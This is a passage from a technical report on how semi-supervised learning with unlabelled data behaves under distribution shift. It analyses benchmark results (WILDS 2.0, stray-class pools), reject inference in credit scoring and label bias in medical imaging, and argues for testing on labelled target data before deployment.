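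### WILDS 2.0

The main early test is WILDS 2.0. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ realistically from the training data because they come from another hospital, country, period or set of people. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of these datasets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. The tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides, classifying land use in satellite images and detecting toxic comments.

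Each dataset has labelled examples from one set of places for training, a second for tuning and a third, the target, for the final test. The unlabelled pool came from the target places where possible, but never included the test examples. Sagawa and colleagues compared the labels-only baseline with three families of methods: self-training, methods that train the network to represent labelled and unlabelled data in similar ways, and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from the pool through a task that needs no class labels. They ran more than 600 experiments and tuned each method on the second set of places, so no target labels influenced the choice of settings.

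### Tumours in a new hospital

In the hospital task, a model predicts whether the centre of a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Three supplied 302,436 labelled patches for training, the fourth supplied the tuning data, and the fifth was the target. The pool held 600,030 patches from the fifth hospital. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so a pool from the new hospital should help a model adapt to its colours.

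The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets. "Familiar hospitals" means new patches from the three training hospitals.

| Method | New hospital | Familiar hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 91.4% (2.0) | 92.3% (0.4) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% (1.7) | 93.2% (0.5) |
| Labels only, altered images | 82.0% (7.4) | 90.6% (1.2) |
| FixMatch | 71.0% (4.9) | 91.3% (1.1) |
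| Labels only, unaltered images | 70.8% (7.2) | 85.8% (1.9) |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% (8.2) | 91.3% (1.3) |

Pseudo-labelling was 0.7 points better than the labels-only baseline on the familiar hospitals but 14.3 points worse on the new one. A developer who tested only on the familiar hospitals would have had no reason to reject pseudo-labelling.

The 0.7-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods are best treated as tied on familiar hospitals. On the new hospital, results varied so much that comparing one run of each method could easily have given the opposite ranking, but the averages are more reliable. Sagawa and colleagues used three to ten runs per method, depending on the dataset. The 14.3-point loss would be about four times its standard error with ten runs and a little over twice with three, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

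Noisy Student's 4.7-point gain is only one to two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But its results varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points instead of 7.4. The lower variation matters because a hospital installs a single model, which may perform differently from the average of ten. The 9.4-point gain from self-supervised pretraining is about as well supported as the loss from pseudo-labelling.

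The choice of baseline also affects whether a method appears to do harm. Randomly changing the colours and shapes of the labelled images raised the baseline from 70.8% to 82.0% on the new hospital, without using any unlabelled images. FixMatch, which also alters its images, scored 71.0%, which is 11 points below the improved baseline but about the same as the original one.

### Why pseudo-labelling may have failed

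Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the timing of the pseudo-labels explains the difference. Plain pseudo-labelling and FixMatch produce new pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, while the model is still poor. Noisy Student starts with the two-step procedure that Zhu and colleagues analysed, so its pseudo-labels come from a model that has finished training on the labelled set. The explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, such as Noisy Student's lack of a confidence threshold.

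The class mix is another possible cause. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but only about 5% of the patches on a typical slide do, and the pool is a random sample of patches. Suppose a model classifies 82% of each kind of patch correctly. In 1,000 pool patches, it would correctly find 41 of the 50 with tumour and wrongly report tumour in 171 of the other 950. Only 19% of its "tumour" pseudo-labels would be right.

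Even perfect pseudo-labels could do harm here. Nearly every pool patch with the new hospital's colours would be labelled "normal", so the model could learn to associate those colours with healthy tissue. The test set is half tumour, so a model that did so would score badly. Its average accuracy would drop much less on whole slides, but it would still miss tumours. Noisy Student did well with the same pool, so the class mix can't be the whole explanation.

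Self-supervised pretraining does not assign class labels to the pool, so it avoids both problems. Sagawa and colleagues used SwAV, which trains a network to put differently altered copies of the same patch into the same cluster. They then trained the network on the labelled patches from the three familiar hospitals. The baseline network for this task had no pretraining, so the gain might be smaller for a developer who starts from a pretrained model, as most now do.

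### Satellite images, comments and sketches

WILDS 2.0 reported clear successes on only two of the eight datasets, the tissue slides and the satellite images. In the satellite task, a model learns to classify 62 types of land use from images taken up to 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. The baseline scored 34.8% (standard deviation 1.5 points), FixMatch 32.1% (2.0) and Noisy Student 37.8% (0.6).

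With true labels for the whole pool, the score was 58.7%. In the worst region, Noisy Student, the most successful method, gained 3.0 of the 23.9 percentage points that full labelling would have given, a benefit ratio of about 0.13. FixMatch's ratio there was about −0.11.

The score on the comments task hardly changed. It is the accuracy for the worst of 16 groups, which combine the identity a comment mentions with whether the comment is toxic. The baseline scored 66.6% (1.6), pseudo-labelling 66.9% (2.6) and pretraining on the pool 65.7% (2.3). Even true toxicity labels for all 1.55 million comments in the pool raised the score only to 69.4%, so better pseudo-labels could not have helped this group much. The pool was also similar to the labelled set, since 92% of its comments came from the same articles.

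Pseudo-labelling cut accuracy from 50.5% to 42.7% in finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, and average precision from 28.3% to 19.7% in predicting the activity of molecules. No method improved on the baseline in identifying animals in photographs from new cameras.

To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on an older benchmark, where the labelled images are photographs and the target images are sketches. FixMatch raised accuracy on sketches from 35.9% to 50.2%, while its accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 82.5% to 80.8%. Results on the familiar data were also misleading in the hospital task, where they showed a small gain despite a large loss on the target data.

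The sketch test also used labelled target images for tuning, a usual practice that Sagawa and colleagues say overestimates performance. Some of these methods' earlier successes may therefore have depended on labels that a real developer wouldn't have.

### Pools with extra classes

An unlabelled pool may also include images from classes that the labelled set lacks. Researchers used to measure the harm from these unseen-class images by fixing the size of the pool and raising their share. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, pointed out that this also removes useful images. If the unseen-class share of a 10,000-image pool rises from zero to 60%, the pool gains 6,000 unseen-class images and loses 6,000 useful ones, and either change could lower accuracy.

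He and colleagues kept the useful images fixed and only added strays. Their models learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 100 labels, and the strays came from the other five. They tested 15 methods at seven levels, from no strays to all 25,000 available, and averaged three runs for each. The table shows some of the results. MTCF and UASD are designed to resist strays.

| Method | Accuracy, no strays | Accuracy, all strays | Slope |
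|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7% | 61.7% | 0 |
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 67.7% | 65.4% | −0.020 |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% | −0.223 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 44.0% | −0.287 |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 69.2% | −0.070 |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% | 0.000 |

The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the seven accuracies, so −0.223 means a fall of about 22 points over the whole range. He and colleagues also measured how much a method's accuracy varied around its average, its worst and best change between neighbouring levels, and the share of steps at which accuracy didn't fall. FreeMatch's worst change was a loss of 16.5 points at the last step.

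He and colleagues conclude that strays do not necessarily hurt and can sometimes help. Their results partly support this, since plain pseudo-labelling and MTCF stayed above the labels-only baseline even with every stray included. But nearly all the methods lost accuracy. FixMatch lost 25 points even though no useful images were removed from the pool, so the new design gives stronger evidence than the old one could that strays harm this method.

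The slope and the other stability measures compare a method only with itself, so they can mislead unless they are reported with the method's difference in accuracy from the labels-only baseline. UASD scores almost perfectly on the stability measures, but its accuracy is the same as the baseline's. MTCF looks less stable, yet even its lowest accuracy was seven points higher than UASD's.

When He and colleagues added 5,000 images from a single extra class, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 71.0%, depending on the class, compared with 61.2% without the extra images. When the extra images were handwritten digits, accuracy was about 70%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and FixMatch's accuracy varies a lot when labels are scarce, so the apparent gains may be due to chance.

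The older design is still useful when a developer can collect or process only a fixed number of images, because each stray then takes the place of a useful image. He and colleagues accept that a fixed pool size is realistic. Their own design is better for deciding whether to remove strays from a pool that already exists.

### Damage that accuracy may miss

In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that an unlabeled pool can damage training without lowering accuracy on a clean test set, an effect they call accuracy masking. They followed the design of He and colleagues, using 40 labels and a fixed pool of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added up to 50,000 stray images from one of six sources. They tested four methods in about 620 training runs.

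They propose four diagnostics that need no labels for the pool:

- the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model is undecided
- how far the predictions concentrate on a few classes
- how far the network's output scores for pseudo-labelled images of a class are from its scores for labelled images of that class
- whether the labelled images and the pool push the network's last layer in the same direction during training.

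A fifth measure compares how often strays and genuine images pass the confidence threshold. It requires knowing which images are strays, so it is only usable in research.

Concentration was the most sensitive of the four. If p(c) is the average probability that the model gives to class c across the pool, and there are K classes, then

concentration = Σ p(c) × ln(K × p(c)).

This measure is zero when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. With ten classes, it is about 2.3 when every prediction goes to the same class. The table shows FixMatch's results when strays made up half of the pool, with standard deviations over five runs.

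| Strays | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% (4.3) | 0.14 (0.08) |
| Photographs of house numbers | 70.5% (5.6) | 0.55 (0.17) |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 62.5% (2.1) | 0.23 (0.15) |

House numbers almost quadrupled the concentration and barely changed accuracy, which Chen and colleagues present as hidden damage. A simpler explanation is that the predictions for the house numbers themselves raised the concentration. If the model spread its predictions for the genuine images evenly over the ten classes and assigned every house number to the same class, that class would get 55% of the predictions and each of the others 5%, giving a concentration of 0.63. A concentration of 0.55 could arise this way even if the model classified genuine images as well as before. Few house numbers entered training, because they cleared the threshold at about 3% of the rate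 for genuine images.

Concentration was also a poor guide to the losses that did occur. Photographs of other objects cut accuracy by almost nine points, but concentration rose by less than its standard deviation. Equal class shares also count as ideal under this measure, so in the hospital pool, where 95% of patches are normal, a perfect model would score 0.49 out of a possible 0.69 for two classes.

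Chen and colleagues recorded each model's best accuracy at any point in training, but averaged the diagnostics over the last ten passes through the data. If a model got worse late in training, only the diagnostics would show it. Some of the masking may therefore come from measuring accuracy and the diagnostics at different points in training. Picking the best point also requires a labelled test set.

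Their accuracy results are clearer. FlexMatch's accuracy fell from 79.2% (2.7) to 64.3% (1.8) when CIFAR-100 photographs made up half of the pool, a loss far larger than the variation between runs.

### An unrepresentative labelled set

In the tests with strays, the labelled images were a fair sample of the target classes and the pool was contaminated. Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024), in *DCAST*, studied the reverse case, in which the pool resembles the target data and the labelled set does not. They grouped similar examples within each class into clusters, then picked 30 examples per class for the labelled set, 27 from one cluster and three from the others. The classes stay balanced, so counting the labels would not reveal the bias.

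Ordinary self-training is a poor remedy for this because picking the most confident predictions tends to add more examples from the same cluster. Tepeli and Gonçalves propose DCAST, which selects varied examples for each class separately. To add three examples to a class, it might take the 30 most confident predictions above a threshold, group them into three clusters, and keep the most confident one from each.

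Tepeli and Gonçalves compared the methods on 11 datasets, with 30 runs on each, and tested on data without the artificial bias. With a small neural network, this version of DCAST was significantly more accurate than the labels-only baseline on all 11 datasets, while ordinary self-training was significantly worse on ten. With random forests and logistic regression, the semi-supervised methods mostly did about as well as the baseline. Tepeli and Gonçalves suspect that these models adapt less because of their regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, but they did not test this.

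The paper is inconsistent about which data ordinary self-training used. In one place it describes both methods as using the same pool, and in another it says that ordinary self-training used the unlabelled test set, which was much smaller. This weakens the comparison between the two methods but does not affect the gain over the labels-only baseline. The tests also measured only overall accuracy, so they do not show how accuracy changed for each cluster, including the neglected clusters that could stand for neglected groups of patients or customers.

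### Predicting the effect without target labels

Developers would like to know in advance whether a pool of unlabeled data will help. Guo and colleagues list this as an open theoretical problem, and the benchmark results don't follow a simple rule.

Experiments disagree on whether stray images harm FlexMatch more when they resemble the labelled classes. Chen and colleagues found that they do. FlexMatch scored 64.3% with photographs of other objects in the pool and 70.5% with handwritten digits. In tests by He and colleagues, digits did more harm, and FlexMatch scored 59% to 62% with them and 64% to 68% with photographs from a single extra class. The two experiments used different networks, numbers of labels and amounts of contamination, and any of these could have reversed the order.

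A method that does well on one dataset can do badly on another. In tests by He and colleagues, MTCF was among the best methods on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 24.8% when the unlabelled data contained no images from outside the labelled classes, compared with 42.2% for the labels-only baseline.

A developer who doesn't know the amount of mismatch can at least weigh the possibilities. Guo and colleagues describe a measure called expected accuracy, which takes the curve of accuracy against the degree of mismatch and weights each point by how likely it is. In the CIFAR-10 tests, FreeMatch was 8.3 points more accurate than plain pseudo-labelling when there were no strays and 21.4 points less accurate with all of them. If those were the only two possibilities, plain pseudo-labelling would have the higher expected accuracy whenever the chance of the second was above 28%. This calculation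 needs accuracy figures from a similar task, and the CIFAR-100 results show how unreliable those can be.

*Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) tested a formula that directly predicts performance after self-supervised pretraining. The test used photographs of office objects, with 155 labelled images from Amazon and 1,550 unlabelled ones from two kinds of camera. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.674, so the predictions accounted for a little under half of the variation. That may be enough to help choose between pretraining methods, but not to rule out a loss in performance.

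Large differences don't always do harm. *PerSPL* (2026) trained models to predict which of two AI-written responses a particular user would prefer. The unlabelled responses still improved overall accuracy when they all came from language models absent from the labelled comparisons. The researchers limit this finding to the shift they tested.

Firmer answers require at least some labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a deployed model's error rate using many model-labelled cases and corrects the estimate with a few human-labelled ones, much like the corrected training loss described earlier.

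## Evidence from lending and medical data

In most experiments so far, researchers started with labelled data and chose which labels to hide. In lending and medicine, whether a label is missing is often related to what the label would be. A lender rejects applicants it expects to default, then never learns whether they would have repaid. A doctor may label the scans of sick patients first and leave ambiguous scans unlabelled. The unlabelled pool then differs systematically from the labelled set, so errors in its pseudo-labels are likely to lean in one direction.

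### Reject inference

Lenders use a scorecard, a model that predicts an applicant's risk of default. They train it on the applicants they accepted but apply it to everyone who asks for a loan. In reject inference, lenders estimate whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, so that they can add them to the training data. In semi-supervised learning terms, the accepted applicants are the labelled set and the rejected ones are the unlabelled pool.

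The crudest way to label rejected applicants is to count them all as defaults. Suppose a lender rejected all 200 applicants from one district, 60 of whom would have repaid. A scorecard retrained on these labels would estimate the district's default rate at 100% instead of 70% and reject the next applicants too. Because the lender makes no loans there, it collects no repayment records that could correct the mistake.

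Self-training is less crude, since it labels rejected applicants with a model trained on the accepted ones. But that model can learn only from applicants accepted under the old scorecard. In the image experiments, the few human labels usually covered every class, whereas a lender may have no true labels for the kinds of applicant it always rejects, so the model has to extrapolate.

The same circularity affects checks on past decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) reports that a scorecard built on accepted Malaysian small businesses rated 256 of 264 rejected ones as high risk, and concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody observed whether the rejected businesses would have repaid, so the result shows mainly that the scorecard and the earlier decisions agree.

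### Testing on applicants accepted without screening

If a lender grants some loans without scoring the applicants, it can observe how people it would normally reject repay. This is expensive because many of them default. Monedo, a German online lender formerly called Kreditech, did this for 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants who had passed the lender's scorecard. The lender also kept the records of 18,047 rejected applicants, whose outcomes are unknown.

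Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, compared methods on both kinds of borrower. The table shows the default rate among the 30% of applicants each model rated safest, and the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random repayer.

| Method | Defaults, accepted applicants | Defaults, unscreened applicants | AUC, accepted | AUC, unscreened |
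|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels-only baseline | 15.6% | 20.6% | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| All rejects labelled as defaults | 15.3% | 27.5% | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Plain self-training | 15.7% | 20.7% | 0.730 | 0.806 |
| Adapted self-training | 15.1% | 20.0% | 0.736 | 0.807 |

Labelling all rejected applicants as defaults performed slightly better than the baseline when tested on accepted applicants, but much worse when tested on unscreened ones. A lender without the unscreened sample could have adopted this method.

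The baseline's default rate was five points higher on unscreened applicants than on accepted ones, but its AUC was also higher. The AUC was probably higher because the unscreened sample includes many plainly risky people, who are easy to rank below the rest, while everyone in the accepted sample had already passed one scorecard. A lender that tested only on accepted applicants would therefore have overestimated its model on default rate and underestimated it on AUC.

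Testing on accepted applicants also did not help in choosing between models. Across 28 versions of self-training, the rank correlation between AUC on accepted and on unscreened applicants was −0.0009. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues propose a substitute metric called kickout, which checks whether the applicants who lose their approval after reject inference are mostly known defaulters. Kickout had a rank correlation of 0.41 with AUC on the unscreened sample. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which evaluates a new semi-supervised method with a variant of kickout, reports a trade-off between kickout and AUC.

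### Bias-aware self-learning

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed the adapted method further on the same data. They argue that plain self-training suits rejected applicants badly because its predictions are overconfident for people unlike those it learned from. It also uses the same confidence threshold for repayers and defaulters, although defaults are more common among rejects. Their version, bias-aware self-learning, works as follows:

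1. Compare the rejected applicants with the accepted ones, and drop those who are most and least similar. Labels for the least similar would be unreliable, and the most similar would add little.
2. Score a random part of the rest with a simple model, logistic regression, whose probabilities are better calibrated than those of a more flexible model.
3. Label only the applicants with the most extreme scores, and take more from the risky end than from the safe end.
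4. Train the final, more flexible scorecard on the enlarged data, and repeat until its estimated performance stops improving.

On the unscreened sample, the average default rate among approved applicants, over the lender's usual approval rates of 20% to 40%, was 23.9% for both the labels-only baseline and plain self-training. It was 22.1% for bias-aware self-training and 31.4% when every reject was labelled as a default. Plain self-training raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.806 without lowering the default rate among approved applicants.

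The default rates explain why the crudest method, which labels every rejected applicant as a default, did so badly. If the lender approved 20% to 40% of applicants, and 39% of approved applicants and 66% of all applicants defaulted, then 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. The method would therefore mislabel roughly one in five of them.

The gain from the bias-aware method is modest. At a 30% approval rate, about 590 loans in the unscreened sample are approved, so a fall in the default rate from 23.9% to 22.1% means about ten fewer defaults. Kozodoi and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant, but their 100 test results reuse the same 1,967 borrowers, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

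In a simulation with known outcomes for every applicant, training only on accepted applicants raised the default rate by six points on average. A method that labelled rejected applicants and added them to the training data recovered about a quarter of that loss. Most measures were best when it labelled only about 9% of the rejects. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the whole population almost perfectly, but the wrong labels cancelled much of the benefit, so a training set that looks representative can still produce a worse scorecard.

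Errors in evaluation were larger than errors in training. In the simulation, testing on accepted applicants gave an estimated default rate of 1.4%, but the true rate was 21.0%. To narrow this gap without an unscreened sample, Kozodoi and colleagues randomly assign each rejected applicant an outcome, using the default probability estimated by an earlier scorecard. They compute the performance measure on accepted and rejected applicants together, then repeat the draw and average the results. On the real data, this cut the typical error in the estimated default rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

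This evaluation depends on the old scorecard's probabilities. Kozodoi and colleagues tested its robustness by flipping outcomes at random and shifting the overall level of the probabilities, and the evaluation still beat a test on accepted applicants. Neither change simulates a scorecard that overstates risk for only one group. In that case, the simulated outcomes would repeat the error, and a new scorecard that also rejected the group would look accurate.

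The unscreened sample makes this evidence more realistic than an experiment with artificial skews. A working scorecard produced the differences between accepted and rejected applicants, and the test borrowers' outcomes are real. But the study is retrospective, so it cannot show how applicants would have responded to a new scorecard. It covers one lender between 2013 and 2019, and it measures accuracy and profit over all applicants, not by sex, region or origin, so it cannot show whether one group bore most of the remaining errors.

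There is less evidence from live use. *Combating Sampling Bias* reports early production results from a lender that used self-training on declined applications. It found that approvals could rise by up to 8.8% at a similar default rate, but an overall approval rate does not show who gets the extra loans.

### When the data cannot settle the question

*Reject Inference* (2025) describes a dispute over methods that infer outcomes for rejected applicants. Some researchers attribute any gain from these methods to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) uses a nationally representative sample of credit records and finds that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy. It is less clear whether a lender can recover the missing outcomes from its own files.

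How well accepted applicants represent rejected ones depends partly on how the lender made its decisions. If an automated scorecard used only recorded information, accepted applicants are a fair guide to rejected ones with the same records, provided the lender accepted some applicants with those records. But staff may override the scorecard, for example by rejecting someone over a court judgment that isn't in the file. Accepted and rejected applicants with identical records can then carry different risks.

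Statisticians sometimes correct for this with a shadow variable, a characteristic that helps predict default but does not affect acceptance once the outcome and the other characteristics are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in the files of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted had defaulted. None of the characteristics qualified, and neither did any in a second, much larger dataset. A bank that wants to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them, so any such characteristic has probably already influenced the bank's decision.

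Repeated retraining can make the problem worse. Bücker cites 2026 work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference can raise accuracy over a retraining cycle while recall collapses. Overall accuracy can hide such a failure. In the German data, a model that predicted repayment for every accepted applicant would be 96% accurate but would find none of the defaulters.

Public inspectors have the opposite selection problem to lenders, because they visit the companies they suspect most. *Classification Approaches for Data With Class Imbalance and Biased Labelled Sample* (de Pinho Uliana, 2024) simulates this problem for the Dutch labour inspectorate, with labels for 5% of companies. When violations were rare and inspections targeted, semi-supervised methods outperformed ordinary training but had higher algorithmic bias by the thesis's measure.

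### Labels that depend on the diagnosis

In *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (2023), Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues studied data in which some classes are more likely to be labelled than others. They call such labels informative. They define φ(k) as the probability that an example of class k has a label. If φ(k) is 1/3, a third of the class is labelled, so each labelled example should count three times in training.

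They estimate it by comparing two proportions:

φ(k) = (labelled examples of class k / all examples) / estimated share of class k among all examples.

The estimated share is the model's average predicted probability for the class, which the method updates during training. This can work because the pool shows which kinds of image are common. If labelled and unlabelled moles look alike, a pool full of mole-like images shows that doctors labelled few of the moles. Sportisse and colleagues offer a second estimator, which finds the labelling probabilities and the classifier that together make the observed data most likely.

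The training loss then becomes

reweighted loss on labelled images + λ × (pseudo-label loss on all images − reweighted pseudo-label loss on labelled images).

This resembles the corrected loss that subtracts a teacher's errors on the labelled set, except that each labelled image has a weight of 1/φ. The weights allow the labelled set and the pool to have different class mixes. The correction is right on average if the estimates of φ are right and if labelled and unlabelled images of the same class look alike.

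The test for informative labels fits the model twice, first with a separate labelling probability φ for each class and then with a single φ for all classes. If the separate values fit much better, labelling probably depends on the class. If labelling does not depend on the class, twice the difference in log-likelihood should approximately follow a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. Sportisse and colleagues call the test a heuristic because they proved this result only for a fixed classifier and conjecture that it also holds when the classifier is fitted.

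### Skin lesions and lung nodules

The first medical test used about 7,000 training images of skin lesions in seven classes. About 71% of the images show ordinary moles. Sportisse and colleagues assumed that a doctor labels 70 images of each class. Roughly 1.4% of the moles would have labels, compared with about 21% of the other lesions, so each labelled mole should count about 70 times.

The test detected this, rejecting equal labelling in all ten runs with p-values below 0.0001. When the researchers hid labels at random instead, the average p-value was 0.68. Reweighting also raised overall accuracy, but an overall figure is misleading here. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two if moles also make up 71% of the test images.

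| Method | All images | Moles | Other six classes (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 57.7% | 66.1% | 37% |
| Reweighted, φ estimated by maximum likelihood | 66.4% | 91.2% | 6% |
| Reweighted, true class shares known | 68.8% | 96.1% | 2% |

Even if moles made up only two thirds of the test images, accuracy on the other lesions would fall from about 41% to 17% with the estimated φ. Those lesions include melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Labelling every image as a mole would be correct 71% of the time, more often than any method in the table.

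As designed, the method minimised the average error over the true mix of images, which favours moles when most images show them. Sportisse and colleagues suggest using such a model to sort moles from other lesions before a doctor reviews the images. That would be risky if the model mistakes many other lesions for moles, as seems likely from the figures. A clinic would need to correct for the labelling and then separately decide how heavily to weigh a missed cancer.

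The second test used chest scans with benign and malignant lung nodules, which experts had scored for how easy they were to see. Sportisse and colleagues assumed that doctors label 90% of the obvious nodules and 10% of the subtle ones, which left 43% of the benign nodules and 8% of the malignant ones without labels. Plain pseudo-labelling correctly classified 54.7% of malignant nodules and 91.1% of benign ones. Reweighting by maximum likelihood raised the first figure to 71.9% and lowered the second to 87.8%. These percentages fit a test set of 64 malignant and 246 benign nodules, so reweighting found 11 more cancers and raised 8 more false alarms.

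This trade-off suits a screening clinic, but its cause is unclear. Benign nodules were less likely to have labels, so reweighting alone should have pushed the model towards "benign", not "malignant". The improvement may come from the part of the loss that subtracts pseudo-label errors. It may also be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the results have no error bars.

Both tests used real images but simulated the reasons for missing labels. In the lung test, the researchers turned the visibility scores into one labelling probability per class, so a subtle malignant nodule was as likely to have a label as an obvious one. If real doctors skipped subtle nodules, the unlabelled images would differ from the labelled ones even within a class, which would break the method's central assumption. Sportisse and colleagues also warn that their approach can do badly on a rare class that always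 has labels, such as a disease that doctors always diagnose. In a handwritten-digit test, reweighting scored 84% to 85% on such a class, compared with 92% for plain pseudo-labelling.

### Machine-made labels and patients' age

Results by patient group are scarce, but *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) reports them by age for models that outline tumours in breast scans. The dataset has two outlines for each patient, one that radiologists made or checked and one from a program trained on other data. The program's outlines are in effect pseudo-labels, although the experiment is not standard semi-supervised learning, which would mix the two kinds.

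Researchers trained one model on expert outlines and another on machine-made ones, with 349 patients in each of three age groups, and compared both models' outlines with the expert ones. The score measures overlap, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Patients | Trained on expert outlines | Trained on machine outlines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or younger | 73.0 | 68.0 | −5.1 |
| Middle group | 73.3 | 71.3 | −2.0 |
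| 55 or older | 77.0 | 74.6 | −2.5 |

Performance fell for every group, and it fell most for the youngest, so the gap between the youngest and oldest grew from 4.0 points to 6.6. This is bias amplification relative to training on expert labels, even though the age groups were the same size. Parikh and colleagues tested whether each gap was statistically significant, but not whether the difference between the gaps was, so exactly how much the gap widened is uncertain.

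Giving each age group the same number of easy and hard cases barely changed the original gap, which was 3.6 points afterwards. Tumours in younger patients were larger and more varied, and Parikh and colleagues conclude that these cases are intrinsically harder to learn. Their results don't show whether extra scans with better pseudo-labels would help.

The machine outlines also distorted the audit. The model trained on expert outlines had an age gap of 5.6 points when measured against the machine outlines, instead of 4.0. Pseudo-labels can hide a disparity when a model has learned to copy them, but here they made the gap look larger.

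*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz, 2025) reports a much larger effect in breast X-rays grouped by scanner manufacturer. The researchers deliberately mislabelled images from one group and trained ordinary supervised models to classify tissue density. When they mislabelled images from the larger group, its true-positive rate was 89.8% if they set the classification cut-off using correctly labelled validation images, but 51.8% if the validation labels were biased too. A small set of trustworthy labels can therefore make a large difference even after training.

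None of these lending or medical studies documents harm from a deployed semi-supervised system. They analyse past applications, archived scans or simulated data, except for the early production results on loan approvals, which report a benefit. The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital may not compare errors by group. Harm is better documented for a different kind of system. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* describes an algorithm that selected too few Black patients for extra care because they had incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients. The flaw was using cost as the label, since unequal access to care had lowered Black patients' costs.

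## Testing on the target data before deployment

Lenders and hospitals may never learn which people were affected by a model's errors, so the best time to look for those errors is before release. The obvious check is to test a label-efficient model on labelled target data, separately for each group, and compare it with a baseline trained on labelled data alone.

Researchers don't always explicitly recommend testing on target data. Zhu and colleagues don't, though they hope in their ethics statement to raise awareness of fairness among people who deploy semi-supervised models, and they call in their abstract for a "multifaceted evaluation" of future methods. They leave open whether a method that is fair on one dataset is also fair on another, which is a good reason to test on the target data. The firmest instructions are in law, where the European Union's AI Act will require companies to test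 "high-risk" AI systems before release.

### Why a labelled sample

Someone has to label a sample of the target data and test the model on it, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy for a group falls, nobody can reliably predict which group that will be, and unlabelled data can't reveal the errors.

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy for a small group falls. Suppose group A makes up 90% of patients and group B 10%. If training on the unlabelled pool raises accuracy from 80% to 83% for A and lowers it from 70% to 60% for B, average accuracy rises from 79% to 80.7%. The smaller the group, the larger the loss an average can hide. A 50-point loss for a group that makes up 2% of patients would lower the average by only one point. Gaps between groups are common in practice. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* cites a review of medical imaging models in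 which nearly all the studies that checked performance by group reported disparities.

The effect of semi-supervised learning on new data is only partly predictable. FixMatch helped on satellite images and hurt on retinal ones, and pseudo-labels narrowed the gender gap in one face experiment and widened it in another. Still, semi-supervised learning is more likely to hurt a group on which the labels-only baseline does badly. A developer who can label only a few target examples could therefore start with that group, though identifying it also takes labels.

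Unlabelled target data can't show that a model is safe unless the developer assumes something about the errors, such as that only the class mix has changed. Suppose two countries grade the same borderline retinal photographs differently, one as moderate disease and the other as severe. Every statistic a developer can compute without labels is the same for both countries, but a model that is right in one is wrong in the other. Developers can still use unlabelled data to look for warning signs, such as hardly any target images clearing the confidence threshold or the model giving almost everyone the same answer.

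Labels from familiar data are a poor substitute for labels from the target data. In the hospital tumour task, pseudo-labelling looked harmless on the familiar hospitals but lost 14 points on the new one.

The case for testing on the target data is weakest when the correct answers are unavailable. A doctor can grade a retinal photograph, but a lender can only find out whether a risky applicant would repay by making the loan. Wang and Russakovsky point to a similar difficulty in predicting crime. Identical images have the same correct label, but two defendants with identical records can behave differently, and an intervention can change the risk that either will offend. The test also can't detect bias that is already in the records used as correct answers, such as arrests.

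### Carrying out the assessment

Suppose a company has trained the retinal model on 400 labelled photographs and a pool of 36,425, and a chain of mobile clinics wants to use it.

The company should begin by recording which clinics, cameras and years the pool came from, and why those patients had their eyes photographed. This takes very little effort when the data arrive and may be impossible later. If all the photographs come from hospital eye departments, the pool probably has more severe disease than the mobile clinics will see.

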